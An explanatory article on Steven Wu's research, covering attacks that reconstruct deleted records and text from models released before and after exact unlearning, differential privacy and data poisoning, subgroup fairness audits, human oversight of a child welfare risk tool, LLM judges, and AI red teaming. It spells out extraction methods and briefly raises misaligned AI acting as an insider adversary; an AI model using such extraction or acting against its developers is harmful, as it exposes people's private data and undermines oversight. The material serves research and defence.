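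A linear regression predicts a number y, such as a person's income, as a weighted sum of their features x. Training picks the weights θ that minimise the total squared error. Suppose a company trains on everyone, giving θ_before, then deletes one person's record (x, y) and retrains, giving θ_after. Write C for the sum of xxᵀ over the remaining records and b for the sum of their xy. At the minimum the derivative of the error is zero, which gives one equation for each model:

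(C + xxᵀ) θ_before = b + xy

C θ_after = b

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

C(θ_before − θ_after) = x(y − xᵀθ_before).

The bracket on the right is a single number, the old model's error on the deleted person. So the left side, which contains only C and the two sets of weights, equals that person's features multiplied by an unknown number.

Most regressions also include an intercept, a feature that equals 1 for everybody, which supplies the missing number. Suppose a model has an intercept and one other feature, and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 5. If deletion changes the weights by (0.2, 1.2), multiplying by C gives (2, 6). The deleted person's intercept feature must be 1, so the attacker divides by 2 to get (1, 3) and learns that the other feature was 3. The old model's error for this person was 2, so adding 2 to its prediction also recovers y.

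An outsider usually won't know C, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public data drawn from the same population. The attack still works if the estimate is off by a constant factor, because the intercept fixes the scale. But the attacker must isolate one deletion. If the company removed two people at once, the same algebra would yield only a weighted sum of their features.

Bertran and colleagues tried this on American census data from three states, using models that predict income. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model fully, and used the versions from before and after the deletion to reconstruct the record almost perfectly. Either version alone reveals very little about a person. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and a standard membership inference attack on a single model did little better than guessing. The researchers extended the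 method to classifiers by approximating the effect of a deletion with second derivatives, and recovered recognisable images from simple models trained on photographs. The results for classifiers were less exact, and for one type the attack did no better than a simple comparison with public records. *ReTrace* later reported better reconstructions using reinforcement learning and extended the approach to text, though the largest model it attacked was the small language model DistilBERT.

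This is consistent with the definition of exact unlearning, which compares the new model with a retrained one. Here they are the same model. The definition doesn't limit what someone can learn from the old and new models together. Bertran and colleagues mention some stricter definitions that do, by requiring protection across the whole sequence of released models.

### Extracting deleted text from language models

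Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. Xiaoyu Wu led the work as an intern at Carnegie Mellon, and Steven Wu is a co-author. The attacker needs the beginning of each deleted passage, such as a patient's name and date of birth at the top of a medical record. The attacker also needs either the model's weights from before and after the deletion or the probabilities that both versions assign to possible next words. Anyone who downloads an open model can keep the old version. For a closed model, the attacker must have saved the probabilities before the deletion.

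To continue a passage, the attacker gives each possible next word the score

log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after),

where w is greater than 1, so the score exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose the old model gives "cough" a probability of 0.4 and "asthma" 0.3, while the new one gives them 0.4 and 0.05. The old model alone would write "cough". With w at 2, the score amounts to p_before² / p_after, which is 0.4 for "cough" and 1.8 for "asthma", so the attacker picks "asthma". A filter discards words that the old model considered extremely unlikely, because exaggeration can otherwise produce nonsense.

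Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on news articles from the MUSE benchmark, on TOFU's invented authors and on general biology papers from WMDP's retain data. They repeated the fine-tuning, leaving out a tenth of the data. This is exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data only, since they did not repeat the pretraining. The table shows how often each attack reproduced the rest of a deleted passage exactly.

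| Data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

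On synthetic medical records, the rate rose from 14% with the old model alone to 21% with both.

The right baseline is the old model alone, because the attacker has it whether or not the company deletes anything. Against that baseline, retraining always made the leak worse, but by very different amounts. For Llama-2-7B on news, most of the leak came from the old model, and the deletion added about five percentage points. For Phi-1.5, the rate more than doubled on two of the three datasets. The attack adds most when the old model has memorised the text moderately well, since there is nothing to add if the model already recites a passage. The best value of w also differs between models. Wu and colleagues found it by comparing outputs with the deleted text, but a real attacker would have to estimate it.

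Deleting many passages at once doesn't seem to help here, although it would make the regression attack less precise. The extraction rate hardly changed with the size of the forget set, probably because the attacker already has the start of each passage and can try to extract each one separately.

Thaker and colleagues saw little point in deletion once a model's weights are public. According to these results, releasing a retrained version can even expose the person who asked for deletion more than doing nothing would. An attacker cannot use this method against a company that keeps its model private and returns only text, without probabilities.

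Wu and colleagues tested two defences on the news articles with Phi-1.5. They first added unrelated text to the second training run, to obscure what the deletion had changed. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text, the attack was only slightly less effective and still worked better than using the old model alone. They then added random noise to each training step, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. With enough noise, an attacker with both versions did hardly better than one with only the old version, but the new model then did barely better on the retain set than a model with no fine-tuning.

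## What do his privacy and fairness research contribute to debates about AI safety?

The most direct link between Wu's work and AI safety is a grant to develop robust unlearning techniques. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $584,108 over two years for research led by Virginia Smith and Wu at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025), the grant came through a call for proposals on technical AI safety, part of Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI.

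The grant pays for building unlearning methods, whereas most of the group's unlearning papers have exposed weaknesses in existing ones. It is hard to tell what the grant has produced. *Breaking the Gold Standard* and BLUR both appeared within about two months of the award, too soon for it to have contributed much to either, and DBLP lists no paper by Wu with "unlearning" in its title from the second half of 2025. On Bluesky, Wu describes his subject as the algorithmic foundations of responsible AI. He doesn't appear to have stated a public view on catastrophic risk, AI regulation or a pause in development.

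His other research matters to AI safety mainly because safety work depends on guarantees and tests, and he has studied how both can mislead.

### One document or thousands

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change an algorithm's output, so it might seem a natural way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The trouble is that such knowledge rarely sits in one record. Suppose k documents discuss a topic, and we remove them one at a time, so that D₀ is the full dataset and D_k lacks all of them. Leaving δ aside, each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and the factors multiply:

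P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D_k) ∈ S].

With ε at 1 and ten documents, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee would still hold if a model gave a dangerous answer once in 22,000 attempts without those documents and almost every time with them. The allowance for rare failures also grows, from δ to about 12,800 times δ. This is the worst case the guarantee allows, and a real model may depend on the documents far less.

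A developer could choose a much smaller ε. To keep the total factor for 5,000 documents at e^1, ε would have to be 0.0002. For a simple count, such as the number of diabetic patients in a hospital, that means adding random noise with a typical size of 5,000. A language model trained under such a strict limit would learn little from any 5,000 documents, whether they were about enhancing viruses or treating the diseases they cause. Differential privacy applies the same limit whatever a document is about, so it can't remove one topic and keep a closely related one.

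Differential privacy is better suited to defending against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to make a model misbehave. If the attacker plants one document, the definition limits how much more likely any particular misbehaviour becomes. The limit weakens with each additional document, so an attacker who can plant hundreds faces almost no limit.

### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

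A fairness test can also mislead if it checks only a few broad categories. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which Wu co-wrote, describes a hypothetical classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people. It passes separate checks on race and sex, although its acceptance rate for each combination of the two is either 0% or 100%.

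Subgroup fairness is the demand that a fairness measure hold for a large class of overlapping groups. For acceptance rates, Kearns and colleagues require every group g in the class to satisfy

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ,

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the unfairness the user will tolerate. For black women in the example, α is 1/4 and β is 1/2, so the product is 0.125. For women as a whole, β is zero and so is the product. A second version compares false positive rates, by applying the same formula only to people whose correct label is negative.

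Multiplying the disparity by the group's size weakens the protection of small groups. A classifier that rejects everyone in a group making up 1% of the population, and accepts half of everyone else, scores about 0.005 for that group, so it would pass with γ at 0.01. Kearns and colleagues include the weighting because small samples don't allow reliable estimates of a disparity. They also consider only groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, because otherwise anyone could call an imperfect classifier unfair by defining a group as the people it got wrong.

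Even simple rules can define a huge number of groups, since thirty yes-or-no attributes have more than a billion combinations. The data needed to estimate all the disparities grows only modestly with the number of attributes, but the computation can grow much faster. Kearns and colleagues show why by treating an audit as a prediction problem. If a classifier treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict its decisions. In the example, someone who guesses "accepted" for black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time.

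Finding a group that a classifier treats unfairly is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than guessing, a problem known as weak agnostic learning. When the classifier accepts half of all people, a group with an unfairness of γ yields a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ, and a rule with that accuracy identifies a group with an unfairness of at least γ/2. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm finds unfair groups in every case, even when the groups are as simple as "black and female and disabled". But ordinary learning methods often do well on real data, and an auditor can use them to search for unfair groups.

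To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner picks a classifier with few errors. The auditor looks for the group with the largest fairness violation and adds a penalty for it. The learner then picks a new classifier that balances errors against the penalties so far. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. One version of the game provably gets close to the best fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds, if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. The experiments used a faster version with a weaker guarantee, and approximated each player's best move with linear regression.

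They tested it on census and police data from 1,994 American communities, to predict which 30% had the most violent crime. The auditor could define groups with 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting low crime would be wrong for 30% of communities. The learner's error ranged from about 12%, with an unfairness of 0.025, to about 21% when the auditor found no unfairness. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could detect therefore eliminated about half of the learner's improvement over always predicting low crime. The results come from the training data, and the records describe communities, not individuals.

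*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which several common fairness methods often satisfied the constraints for single attributes but substantially violated them for groups defined by combinations of attributes. The problem is common, though the toy example is an extreme case of it.

The failures that Kearns and colleagues describe in subgroup fairness resemble those that Thaker and colleagues describe in unlearning benchmarks, although neither paper makes the comparison. An unlearned model can do well on forget questions and on retain questions, then fail when one prompt combines them. An auditor in Kearns's sense would search for the kind of question on which the model does worst, instead of averaging over two fixed lists. The analogy is limited because a fairness auditor starts with a known population and a defined class of groups,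 while unlearning researchers have no agreed class of questions to search. The proof of hardness doesn't carry over to language models either, but in both cases a search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists.

### Can people correct an algorithm?

Testing an algorithm alone may also reveal little about its effects if people make the final decision. Many proposals for safe AI rely on such human oversight, and Wu helped study it in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare workers there decide which reports about families to investigate, using a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported that the workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic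 Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation. The table shows the corrected share of children whose cases led to an investigation, in referrals where workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
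| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The original figures were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the main finding still held after the correction. But the bottom row is hypothetical. Its percentages equal the shares of children the tool labelled high risk, so the comparison assumes a county that investigates all of those children and nobody else. A different cut-off would give a different gap.

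The first row shows that workers' decisions were about as unequal before the tool arrived as afterwards, so they may have prevented the tool from widening the gap mostly by deciding much as they always had. That is a form of oversight, but it is different from examining each score and correcting the bad ones. Stapleton and colleagues warn that other changes over the same period could confound a comparison of before and after.

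The correction overturned one result, that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. They already doubted the measure, because an investigation can change the outcome the tool is trying to predict. The workers also had different outcomes in mind, so scoring them on the tool's outcome means judging them at "a game they are not actually playing".

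At another child protection agency, an algorithm seems to have helped correct workers' decisions, rather than the reverse. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that access to the algorithm's risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The Allegheny study compares workers with a hypothetical automatic system, while this experiment measures the effect of giving people the score, which is closer to what an agency needs to know before adopting one. Both studies concern decisions that trained people already made without AI, so they don't show how well people would oversee a system whose work they could not do or check themselves.

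### When more than one rating is right

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to rate the output of other models, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. In a safety test, a judge might count how often an attack gets a model to produce something toxic. To check the judge, evaluators usually ask several people to rate the same answers, combine their ratings into one "gold label" per answer, and measure how often the judge's rating matches it.

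This assumes that each answer has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which Wu co-wrote, studies what happens when several ratings are defensible. For example, a remark may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Most evaluations force people to choose one option anyway. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each person for a "response set" of all the ratings that person considers reasonable.

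Suppose 60% of people think an answer could reasonably be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic", and the other 40% accept only "not toxic". If everyone must pick one label and the first group picks "toxic" a quarter of the time, 15% of all the labels will be "toxic". The result would be the same if 15% of people were sure the answer was toxic and 85% were sure it was not. A cautious developer would want to block the answer in the first case and perhaps allow it in the second, but can't distinguish the two cases from forced choices alone.

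The bigger problem is that when two ratings both seem reasonable, people and language models may choose differently. A judge that also finds both ratings reasonable, but tends to pick "toxic", will seem to disagree with the human raters. Another judge may match their forced choices while interpreting the answers quite differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the work, describes the consequences for safety tests. If a judge calls fewer answers toxic than people would, the test underestimates how often an attack succeeds, and the tested model looks safer than it is.

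Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the difference was usually smaller. Response sets require more work from human raters. An easier fix is sometimes to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

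The point applies to some of the unlearning experiments too. Several grades might have been defensible for questions like the one Hu and colleagues asked about the One Ring and the Elder Wand, and a single number per answer can't show that.

Disagreement between people also causes problems when developers use their judgements to train a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually turns people's choices between pairs of answers into one score per answer. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Gokul Swamy wrote with Wu and others in 2024, treats the choice of answers as another two-player game. The solution is a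 mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, the mixture gives each answer a third of the time. According to a summary Wu shared on Bluesky, the experiments ranged from small demonstrations to large simulated control tasks.

### Attacking the whole system

A reliable judge can count successful attacks, but someone still has to choose which attacks to try. Red teams do this by acting as adversaries. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which has Wu among its seven co-authors, argues that AI red teams should work as a branch of cybersecurity. It starts with a review of the literature on AI and cybersecurity red teams. None of the 69 cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All 99 AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses or exploiting them.

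Real attackers ignore this division, because a chatbot or AI agent is a model inside layers of ordinary software, and they will use whichever part is weakest. Sinha and colleagues also point out that safe components can interact to make an unsafe system, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, neither of which would show up in tests of the model alone.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow several habits from cybersecurity. One is to specify a realistic attacker before testing. They note that jailbreak research has been criticized for ignoring whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. Thaker and colleagues ask much the same of unlearning researchers. Another habit is to agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope of a test, protect honest testers from legal trouble and settle when they may publish. A third is coordinated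 disclosure, so that everyone affected by a flaw hears about it. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data from language models. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Cybersecurity teams would have to change as well, because many flaws in AI models have no known repair. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, for more than a decade but have made little progress in making models robust to them. Sinha and colleagues compare them with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix. The industry manages Spectre by blocking known attacks and adding layers of protection. Approximate unlearning could be one such layer for AI models, alongside filters and limits on access, at least while the developer keeps the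 weights private.

Some researchers think AI differs too much from other software for cybersecurity's approach to work. They propose separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and reward programmes for finding them, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI's vulnerabilities are not different in kind, even if the systems are, because an attacker takes the easiest route. This is convincing for outside attackers, but it doesn't settle whether existing institutions have the expertise to handle problems such as a chatbot that harms its users' mental health. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists for such cases.

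The reply is weakest for misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and is itself the adversary. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, though they expected the concern to grow as agents became more capable, which has since happened. They suggest a parallel with insider threats, where a trusted employee abuses their access. Organisations already limit what one employee can do alone, and they could restrict an AI agent in the same way. But Sinha and colleagues mention the parallel only in passing, and they don't recommend a way for a red team to test a model that might be working against the team.
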